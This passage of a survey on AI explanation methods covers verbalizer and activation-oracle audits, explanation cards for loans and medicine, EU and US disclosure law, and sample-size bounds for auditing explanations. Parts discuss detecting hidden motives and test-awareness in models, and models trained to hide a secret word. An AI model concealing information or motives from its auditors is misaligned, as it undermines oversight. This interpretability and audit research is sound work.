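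In five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language it eventually used well before the switch. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer wasn't just adding foreign languages at random.

The model seemed fixed on the user's supposed native language, with hardly any evidence for it. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, which would have taught the model to search English prompts for traces of another language. They looked for such data and found it.

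| Claim | Test that could defeat it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The word "vodka" causes the Russian reply | Replace it with "champagne" | Defeated: the reply is still in Russian |
| The model represents the coming language before it switches | Count mentions of that language and of others | Survived in all five conversations |
| The training data pair translated prompts with untranslated replies | Search the data | Survived: the researchers found such pairs |
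| Those pairs cause the switching | Retrain without them and see whether it stops | No result given |

The third claim no longer depends on the verbalizer, since anyone with access to the data can read the pairs. The second is weaker because all five conversations ended in a switch, so they can't show how often the model represents a foreign language but still answers in English. The fourth is very plausible, but data can fit a hypothesis without having caused the behaviour.

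The case also doesn't prove that the verbalizer was necessary, because language models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But the researchers were right to follow the lead, wherever it came from, because the effort of searching the data is small compared with the harm of releasing a faulty model.

### Putting a number on a verbalizer's answer

A verbalizer's guesses and certainties come in the same tone, so it is hard to tell how much confidence each claim deserves. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to attach a confidence to an answer. The researchers used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. An activation oracle read a model's activations and had to name the word from 20 possibilities. They tested four oracles, with 6,000 samples for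 each method.

A good confidence should be *calibrated*, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b |,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. The confidence should also separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures (0.5 is again no better than guessing). The ranges below cover the four oracles.

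| Source of the confidence | Answers correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
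| Probability of the answer when the oracle must choose from the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right in 21.7% of cases, a calibration error of 0.783. For a model whose secret word was "blue", another oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. When confidence was instead measured by agreement among 20 samples, the right answer scored 75% and the wrong one 10%.

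Having the oracles choose from a list worked best, partly because it prevents vague answers. When they wrote freely, nearly all their wrong answers named none of the 20 words. Some were words like "secret" or "password", and others were blank. Given the list, the oracles chose the right word in a third to a half of those cases, so they had extracted more information from the activations than their written answers showed.

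Torrielli and colleagues recommend scoring a list of candidates when the auditor can write one, and otherwise sampling 20 answers and using their rate of agreement. Five secret words with known answers are enough to tune how random the sampling is. With more known answers, a rescaled probability of the answer words works about as well and requires only one answer instead of 20.

Both recommendations have a weakness in a real audit. The probabilities over a list always add up to 1, so if the true answer is missing, a wrong one can still look certain. The researchers acknowledge that somebody searching for an unknown motive usually has no list and no known answers, and they suggest using the confidence only to decide which answers to check first. Agreement measures only consistency. The verbalizers that answered from stereotypes about people's names would probably have repeated the same stereotype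 in most of 20 samples. The secret-word task can't reveal this problem, because nothing outside the activations favours the right word.

### People who cannot run the tests

All this advice assumes a user with access to the model, and most people affected by a decision have none. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a rejected loan applicant who understands the decision but can't challenge it. She can't test whether a change would alter the outcome or see how similar applicants were treated. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites Grote and Paulo's view that reading such explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject, which one can't expect of lay people.

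*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people who want to know how to get a different decision from people who think the decision was wrong. A rejected loan applicant who would have repaid needs evidence of that, and learning that a larger balance would have got her approved doesn't provide any. The paper finds counterfactuals, LIME and anchors of limited value for this purpose.

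The objection is right about who can run the tests, but the tests are still possible. A single query to the bank's model would have shown the 32-year-old applicant in the earlier example that her plan would fail. *Beyond Explanation* proposes a legal right to submit changed inputs and see the results without learning how the model works inside, but dishonest applicants could use the same queries to find out which false entries win approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about counterfactuals, which are among the easiest explanations for a rejected applicant to use and also the most useful for gaming the model.

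A patient is in a harder position, because even the doctor who receives the explanation usually can't query the model freely. The hospital or the supplier has to test it beforehand and pass on the results, for instance on an explanation card. Until they do, a doctor can treat an explanation as a reason to look at the patient's records again, but not as a reason to change the treatment.

Moving the work to specialists helps only if they know how to do it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had either never evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet about three quarters said the methods had been at least moderately helpful.

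### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers think high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of this kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for models simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short list of rules. Rudin points out that if an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

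Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model to approximate COMPAS, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Because of that correlation, the approximation could fit well and still give the wrong reason. A list of three rules using age and the number of past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one mistake.

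A readable model can also expose errors in what it has learned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an additive model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One of its curves showed that asthma *lowered* the predicted risk. Fewer asthmatic patients had died because hospitals treated them aggressively, so sending them home as low-risk would have been dangerous. A complex model could have applied the same rule without anyone noticing.

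Defenders of complex models say these models are more accurate, but Rudin calls this a myth for data with meaningful features, such as age or income. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compares complex models with an additive model on 13 datasets. The complex models had an average AUROC of 0.917, and the additive model had 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer also built a predictor by adding up curves made from the complex models' SHAP scores, and it scored 0.895. They see this as evidence against Rudin's view because a user can keep the more accurate model and still learn nearly as much from its explanations, but they don't consider the question settled.

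The accuracy gap is real but small, and the comparison leaves out part of Rudin's argument. In a project on New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data, which a comparison on fixed datasets can't measure. The second half of Selbæk and Hammer's argument is less convincing. Their SHAP predictor reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the complex models' predictions, so it can be nearly as accurate as those models overall and still misdescribe how they treated a particular applicant. An additive model's curves are exact for every applicant, so a developer who chooses a complex model for such decisions ought to show that the extra accuracy justifies losing that exactness.

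A readable model doesn't make its readers careful. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct it when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the apartment's odd features. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) examines how readers can take explanations from transparent models to mean more than they specify. A readable model removes the doubt about whether the explanation is faithful, but its users still need to state what they are concluding and how they would find out if it were false.

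A readable model is often a realistic choice for a loan decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer readable models wherever they are feasible, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build a large language model that is readable by design.

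## What providers should record and what the law asks them to disclose

Most people who receive an explanation can't test it, so they depend on what the provider of the AI system has tested and written down. Researchers have proposed several forms for these records. The law already requires some disclosure, but in much vaguer terms than the researchers use.

### A record of a failure regime

To act on a failure regime, a user needs a record with six entries: the method, the claim, the condition, what the failure looks like, which test detects it, and what to do if the test goes badly. The table fills in these entries for one regime per method, using failures from earlier sections.

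| Method and version | Claim | Condition of failure | Visible symptom | Test that detects it | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: default SHAP, with its background dataset | "This patient's predicted risk would rise with age" | Other features' scores also change with age | Often none in the age plot | Vary age for similar patients and compare the predictions with the plot | Drop the plot and report the predictions |
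| Counterfactual: search program and trained model | "You will get the loan once you have $14,000" | The applicant's other features will leave the region where the advice holds | None the applicant can see | Compute the region, or query the model with the applicant's plan | State the region, or look for advice with a larger one |
| Sparse autoencoder: type, size, layer and training text | "This feature stands for authority" | The feature responds to a piece of text, and the describing model adds the meaning | The same letters in nearly every active passage | Count the different words that activate it, and repeat the analysis on random networks | Describe it only as a response to that text |
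| Circuit: search method and all settings | "The behaviour happens in the early layers" | Other defensible settings give other circuits | A rerun with another measure of success gives a different answer | Repeat the search across all the settings and count how many agree | Report all the circuits, or make no claim about location |
| Verbalizer: target model, layer and training run | "The model has a hidden motive" | The text identifies the activation without describing it, or draws on the verbalizer's own knowledge | Invented names and quotations elsewhere in the text | Steer the model with an edited description, and run the verbalizer on a model without the motive | Treat the claim as a lead and look for other evidence |

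The version has to be exact because a small change, such as a different background dataset for SHAP, can alter what the method computes. The provider needs to set a pass mark before the test, such as the share of analyses that must agree on a circuit's location.

If a regime has no visible symptom, the provider should write "none" instead of leaving the entry blank, because users tend to find a tidy result reassuring. In the heart disease example from Günther and colleagues, the only clue that the age plot was misleading was in the plot for another feature, chest pain during exercise. Among similar patients who all had this pain, its score ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so something else, possibly age, was changing it.

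### From model cards to explanation cards

Günther and colleagues trace their explanation cards to model cards, which describe a trained model (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019), and datasheets, which describe a dataset (Gebru and colleagues, 2021). In 2023, Boggust and colleagues extended the idea to explanation methods with saliency cards, a framework for describing and comparing methods that produce saliency maps.

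An explanation card accompanies a single explanation. A developer choosing a method can use a saliency card or a failure record, but an applicant needs the test result for her own case, because a method that is often unstable can still give her stable advice.

To make a card, the provider derives a technical guarantee about the explanation and then translates it into plain language. Software can do most of this by inserting the computed values into a text template, but each combination of explanation method and use needs its own template, because a doctor and a loan applicant want to draw different conclusions and have different background knowledge. So far, Günther and colleagues have designed cards only for tabular data, one kind for counterfactuals and one for SHAP.

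### A loan applicant's card, sentence by sentence

The main example uses a decision tree trained on credit data from southern Germany, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). Let f be the model's score and t the threshold for approval. The applicant is x₀, with f(x₀) < t, and the counterfactual is x_C. The table paraphrases the card and gives the guarantee behind each sentence.

| What the bank tells the applicant | Guarantee behind it |
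|---|---|
| The system denied your application because you have no savings. | f(x₀) < t, and the counterfactual in the next sentence |
| To get a loan when you reapply, open a savings account and increase your savings to 100 DM. | f(x_C) ≥ t |
| This holds as long as you don't open a checking account and your savings are above 100 DM. | *Stability of the counterfactual*: f(x) ≥ t for every x in a box l < x < u around x_C. The box has no upper limit on savings, so the advice is also *monotone* in savings. |
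| Your housing and any other credits make no difference. | The box has no limits on these features: l = −∞ and u = ∞. |
| Changes in other features, such as your job or the number of your dependants, may alter the decision. | None: the guarantee ends at the edge of the box. |
| In these cases, your new application may fail. | None, for the same reason |
| Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same decision and the same advice. | *Stability around the input*: f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) for every x in a box around x₀ |

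These correspond to the three assumptions the loan applicant in the earlier example made without knowing whether they were true. The guarantees are exact because the model is a single tree.

The wording is less exact than the mathematics. "Because" is justified only in the sense that savings of that size would have changed the decision. Another change might also have been enough, so the lack of savings may not be the main reason. The sentence about housing is certain only inside the box, since the tree may use housing elsewhere. Someone with exactly 100 DM has followed the advice but is outside the range the card's guarantee covers.

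The age limit could cause more trouble. The region for similar applicants is the overlap between the applicant's own leaf of the tree and the counterfactual's box, so the limit of 26.5 years could come from either. If it comes from the box, the advice is no longer guaranteed once the applicant passes that age. The card covers this only with its general warning about other features, which is little help to a 26-year-old who needs a year to save the money. The provider knows every limit of the box and could print them all.

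A second card shows how stating the box can prevent a mistake. Its model predicts whether a person has a high income, and the advice is to obtain a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice still holds if the person works more than 32 hours, but only if their education does not exceed a master's degree. A reader who saw the counterfactual without the box would probably assume that a doctorate could only help.

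### A SHAP card for a doctor

The medical card starts with the prediction. The patient's score is 0.565, and the model classifies anyone with a positive score as sick. The card then gives the region that the rest of it applies to, which is a box around the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. The box covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, a cholesterol level of 157 to 325, and similar limits on other measurements.

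The card then has one plot for each feature. In the age plot, a red dot marks the patient's own SHAP score and blue dots mark the neighbours' scores. A line fitted to the dots estimates how age affects the prediction. Two dotted lines mark the band described earlier, which shows how far the prediction can move when only age varies.

One card, for a forest of 100 trees with no limit on their depth, had dotted lines so far apart that the plot showed almost nothing about the effect of age. That card is still useful, because it stops the doctor from relying on the plot. But someone has to decide how far apart is too far, and most doctors have no basis for deciding.

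The evidence here is also weaker than on the loan card. The dotted lines come from a sample of patients, so an unusual patient inside the box could still fall outside them. A provider can give a firmer guarantee by proving that the score of each feature j changes by at most ε_j anywhere in a region. Günther and colleagues show that, for a model whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, the explanation is then informative if the region has a positive probability and

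ε₁ + … + ε_d < f(x₀) or ε₁ + … + ε_d < 1 − f(x₀).

This standard is easy to meet. If the prediction is 0.7, a total tolerance of 0.69 passes, although the doctor then learns only that the predictions for patients in the region are at least 0.01. Even an explanation proven to be "informative" may therefore be of very little use, so the provider has to print the tolerances themselves.

### What researchers should report

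Cards are for the people who receive explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting list for the researchers who produce them:

- **Target.** The behaviour and the inputs under study, the questions the explanation should answer, the permitted form of explanation, and the measure of error.
- **Residual error.** How wrong the chosen explanation still is. If even the best one has a large error, the permitted form is too simple.
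- **Identifiability.** Whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If several fit equally well, the researcher reports all of them.
- **Uncertainty.** How much the result varies with the data, the random seed, the training checkpoint and the choices made in the analysis.
- **Nulls.** How the same method scores on control systems, such as networks with random weights.
- **Scope.** Whether the claim describes, predicts or identifies a cause, what it assumes, and which alternatives remain open.

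The entry on nulls would have exposed the problem with the probe that found sentiment in a random language model. With the entry on scope, the claim would have been only that the activations contain information about sentiment.

The list requires less work than it may seem to. Researchers can skip the formal notation as long as they could state the target if asked. They can estimate uncertainty from activations they have already saved. The list isn't meant for exploratory work, which produces hypotheses without testing them.

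The paper acknowledges one loophole, which is that a researcher can choose the questions so that a favoured explanation wins. The list makes this choice visible but doesn't prevent it. Mahale asks for more when a company wants to file a claim with a regulator about a circuit. The company would have to cite a source for every setting that a competent analyst might use, publish the program that turns a circuit into a sentence, and report how many analyses it discarded under each setting.

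### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, according to an overview on Mondaq. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's definitions. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, as a bank or hospital might.

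Three sets of duties fall on providers:

- **Annex IV** lists what the technical documentation for the authorities must contain. In the passages that Mahale quotes, this includes the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. (By Mahale's own criterion, claims about circuits vary too much between analyses to serve as this kind of evidence.)
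- **Article 13** requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information", in the wording that RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* reproduces. Where applicable, these instructions cover the system's ability to explain its output and the information needed to interpret it.
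- **Article 14** concerns human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed these three provisions without changing their wording. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without a provider writing the instructions that Article 13 requires.

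**Article 86** lets a person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer relies on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Günther and colleagues suggest that deployers could draw on a card from the provider for this explanation.

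It is less clear when this right starts. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, and the amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The right therefore formally exists already. But the postponed parts include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions, and it applies to deployers as well as providers. On a literal reading, an applicant whom a private bank rejects today can't yet use Article 86. Courts may read these provisions differently.

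The amendment also added the closest thing in the Act to a failure record. When another company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, for instance by modifying it substantially, the new Article 25(2) requires the original provider to tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", where this is relevant to meeting the Act's requirements. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It also concerns the AI system in general, so a provider might not think to include the failures of its explanation method. Article 25(2) doesn't require the provider to give this information to the doctor or the applicant.

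### Privacy law and credit law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) explains that Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Legal scholars long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of how the system works.

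In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. It ruled that a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might.

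That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company could therefore satisfy the court with a true statement about one point, and the recipient could still make the same mistakes as the loan applicant. The right also covers only decisions under the GDPR's rules on solely automated decision-making, so it may not apply to a bank whose employees really make the final decision.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. Under the rule that Chung and colleagues quote, these reasons must be "specific" and give the main grounds for the decision. A lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

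Chung and colleagues think this rules out any black-box system whose main factors nobody can isolate. That seems too optimistic, because SHAP and LIME will produce a ranked list of factors for any model, whether or not the list is reliable. In the earlier credit risk example, a lender using LIME might give home ownership as the main reason for a rejection, while one using SHAP on the same model might leave it out. An applicant needs to know the method and its baseline to understand what "main reason" means.

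### Whether any law requires a faithful explanation

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | Applies from | Closest it comes to requiring a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Provider to authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | An assessment of the measures that help people interpret outputs |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Instructions must be "correct" |
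| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the people overseeing the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | 2 August 2026 on paper | Explanations must be "clear and meaningful" |
| GDPR | Company that controls the data to the person | 2018 | The explanation must cover the principles actually applied |
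| US credit rule | Lender to applicant | Already in force | Reasons must accurately describe the factors considered |

None of these rules requires anyone to show that an explanation is faithful, and none specifies a test, an acceptable error rate or a control. The GDPR and the US credit rule do require the explanation to be true. A lender that gives a false reason may be breaking the law, but the rejected applicant can't tell from the letter that the reason is false, and the lender may not know either if it has never tested its explanation method.

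Technical standards could fill this gap for the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, and a provider that follows the final versions will be legally presumed to comply. If the standards include a test of explanations, most providers will probably run it. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists delays to these standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

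### Who answers for a wrong conclusion

Günther and colleagues argue that cards shift responsibility from the user to the provider. A bank that issues a card commits itself to a region in which the model approves everyone. If a rejected applicant reapplies from inside that region and the same model rejects her again, she can prove the bank wrong without access to the model or knowledge of statistics. Without the card, the bank could reply that its counterfactual was true and that she had read too much into it.

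For this to work, the card has to identify the model it describes and give the date until which the bank will stand by the card. The published loan card does neither, so the bank could retrain its model and respond that the card was correct when issued.

Chung and colleagues worry that AI governance will become a "box-ticking" exercise that gives people a false sense of security. Cards carry this risk because the templates that make them easy to produce also let a provider issue thousands that nobody reads. The provider also writes its own verdict and chooses which counterfactual to offer, which features to mention and how large a region to examine. It can protect itself with a warning that other changes "may" alter the decision, so a card could be entirely true and still not help the applicant.

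There is little evidence yet on whether cards help readers. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, but they cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they were presented as regions. The online test by Xuan and colleagues gives reason for caution, because a brief general note helped readers much less than a chatbot that responded to their particular conclusions. A good card also addresses particular conclusions, but only those the provider anticipated.

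Each side is right about some of the sentences on the card. Responsibility moves to the provider when a sentence is specific enough for an outsider to refute, such as a guarantee of approval for savings above 100 DM, but stays with the reader when the sentence is a general warning. A regulator that wanted cards to be more than a formality could require them to state the model version, an expiry date, every limit of the region and the results of any checks that failed.

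Such guarantees are available for decision trees and some other models of tabular data. Nobody has an equivalent for a verbalizer's statement that a model suspects it is being tested, because no theorem gives a region in which the statement must be true. The provider's card for that statement could accurately report only how often the verbalizer made the same claim about models known to have the suspicion, and how often it did so about models known to lack it.

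## What an auditor can verify, and with what access

Some providers have a reason to overstate how well their own explanations perform. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, as when a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, interests conflict. For example, a bank that refuses a loan may have to explain its decision to an applicant who could use the explanation to show discrimination, so the bank benefits from giving an explanation that nobody can contest.

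The bank also controls nearly everything that shapes the explanation: the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and any reference data it needs. Each choice has several defensible options, which can give very different explanations. For a typical black-box model trained on a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

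A provider can therefore pick a flattering explanation without saying anything false. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest provider could produce explanations that look better than the model behind them. Most providers may never do this, but an applicant who receives a letter can't tell whether the provider is honest.

### The least an auditor might get

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out what an outside auditor can establish with very little access. The auditor has a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each. A regulator might have this access, or a group of customers who pool the decisions and explanations they received.

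In their framework, a local explanation of a case x consists of a region R around x and a simple rule g, which should match the model f inside R. For an anchor, the region might be "income below $40,000 and age below 30" and the rule "denied". Gradient methods and LIME fit less neatly, but one can read them as giving a linear rule for a small ball around x. Three quantities describe such explanations:

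- The *local loss* is the share of cases in R on which g and f disagree.
- The *explainability loss* is the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses.
- The *locality*, λ, is the smallest share of the data that falls in any explained region.

Suppose 200 sampled applicants fall in the anchor's region, and the bank approved 30 of them. The estimated local loss is 0.15, which is above the threshold if γ is 0.1. If 4% of all the bank's explanations have a local loss of at least γ, the explainability loss is 0.04.

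A low loss means little unless the reader also knows the size of the region R. If R contains only x, a rule that just repeats the decision has zero loss, but the reader learns nothing from it about anyone else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that a low loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A rule can match the model throughout a large region and still leave out the feature that mattered most.

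### How many cases the auditor needs

An auditor checks an explanation by looking at other cases in the region it covers. If that region holds a share λ of the data, it will contain about nλ of n sampled cases. If λ is one in a million and the auditor has 10,000 cases, the region will usually contain only the case being explained, so the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an upper bound, a number of cases that is always enough. Their auditor splits the sample in two, takes explanations from one part and tests them on the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs

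n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where ε₂ is the permitted error in the explainability loss and ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold. If γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, for example, the auditor may misclassify explanations whose local loss is between 0.09 and 0.11.

The term 1/ε₂² is the number of explanations to inspect, like the sample size of an opinion poll. The other term is usually much larger, because measuring a local loss to within γε₁ takes about 1/(γε₁)² cases inside the region, and only a share λ of the sample falls there. With locality, threshold and both tolerances at 0.1, the auditor inspects about 100 explanations. Each region needs 1/0.01² = 10,000 cases, and one sampled case in ten falls in the smallest region, so the auditor needs a sample of 100,000 cases. If the smallest region holds one case in a thousand, the sample grows to 10 million.

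The formula somewhat overstates the number of cases needed. By a standard sampling-error calculation, about 3,500 cases are enough to measure a local loss near 0.1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That would lower the total from 100,000 to about 35,000, before any allowance for checking many regions at once. A large lender has records of that many decisions, but a group of customers probably doesn't. Customers' pooled refusal letters also aren't a random sample, which the theorem requires.

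The lower bound is a number of cases that is *not* always enough. For any auditor and almost any distribution of data, there are a model and a set of anchor-like explanations with locality λ that defeat the auditor. It gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time if it has no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1. Both bounds therefore grow roughly as 1/λ, and the size of the smallest region largely determines the cost of the audit.

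The proof has to rule out the possibility that an auditor succeeds by combining weak evidence from many regions with few cases each. If two cases in the same region gave even a slight clue, the auditor could start gathering evidence with only about 1/√λ cases, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore construct models for which fewer than m cases in a region give no information about the quality of the explanations, where m is roughly 1/ε. Some region is likely to collect m cases only once n reaches about 1/λ^(1 − 1/m), which explains the exponent.

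With tolerances of 0.01, the proof shows that an audit can fail with up to about 73,000 cases if the smallest region holds a billionth of the data, and with up to about 42 million if it holds a trillionth. This lower bound doesn't apply to the example with 0.1 throughout, because it requires tolerances below 1/48 and a locality below the square of the tolerance. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a learning theory paper, also supports the conclusion that very small regions require very large samples.

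### How small the regions are

An explanation may have to cover very little data to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data spread over three concentric spheres, a third on each. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two spheres in the other. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball containing the point and a flat boundary meant to separate the model's two classes inside the ball. If the ball is large, it includes curved layers that no flat boundary can separate. In d dimensions, either the boundary puts at least a sixth of the data in the ball on the wrong side, or the ball holds at most 3^(1 − d) of all the data.

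| Dimensions | Largest share of the data in an accurate region | Upper bound's main term, with threshold and tolerance at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 810,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 197 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion (3^−19) | 11.6 trillion |

Twenty features is an ordinary number for a credit model, and no lender has a billion applicants.

These results describe worst cases, though. The example is built to get harder as the number of dimensions rises, because the gaps between the spheres shrink. The example also uses linear rules in balls, while the lower bound is for constant rules in boxes, so together they don't prove that any one method is impossible to audit.

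Anchors on real tables can cover many people. In an experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues on American census data, the anchor for one 38-year-old farm worker applied to 7,438 test records, and the model gave 95% of them the same prediction. A stricter setting produced an anchor that applied to 1,690 records, 98% of which received the same prediction. An auditor could check either anchor from published decisions alone. But locality is a minimum over everyone in the set, so one person with a tiny anchor removes the guarantee for the whole set. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, but expect the regions to be extremely small for images.

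The framework doesn't apply to SHAP because SHAP scores come without any indication of which other cases they cover, so an auditor has nothing to compare them with. If an explanation card specified the region it covers, the auditor could test that claim.

### Explanations that never repeat

Dasgupta and colleagues' consistency test also needs only decisions and explanations. They express it as a score and add a second score, sufficiency. Suppose a program labels a photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". *Consistency* is the chance that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label. *Sufficiency* is the chance that another photograph containing a zebra is also labeled "savannah", whatever explanation the program gave for it. Averaging either measure over all cases gives a score for the whole system. For anchors, sufficiency is 1 minus the average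 local loss.

To estimate consistency from a sample, the auditor takes each case in turn and finds the share of *other* cases with the same explanation that got the same decision. A case whose explanation appears only once counts as zero. Suppose ten applicants receive letters:

- Four letters cite low savings, and the bank refused all four applicants. Each scores 1, for a total of 4.
- Four cite a short credit history. The bank refused three of these applicants, who score 2/3 each, and approved one, who scores 0. The total is 2.
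- Two letters give reasons that appear nowhere else, and score 0.

The estimate is 6/10, or 0.6. The two unusual letters may be perfectly good, but the sample can't show it.

This caution can make a faithful method look very poor. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews, then used samples of 1,000 reviews to compare four ways of highlighting the words that explained each classification.

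| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency | Share of explanations that were unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The true scores in the last row are both 1 because two reviews with exactly the same words get the same judgement. The estimates are 0 because no explanation occurred twice. A decision tree that served as its own explanation also had true scores of 1, but when it had 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9. Dasgupta and colleagues also proved that this method cannot verify some explainers. When every explanation is unique, a perfect explainer and one that scores 0.5 can produce identical evidence in every finite sample.

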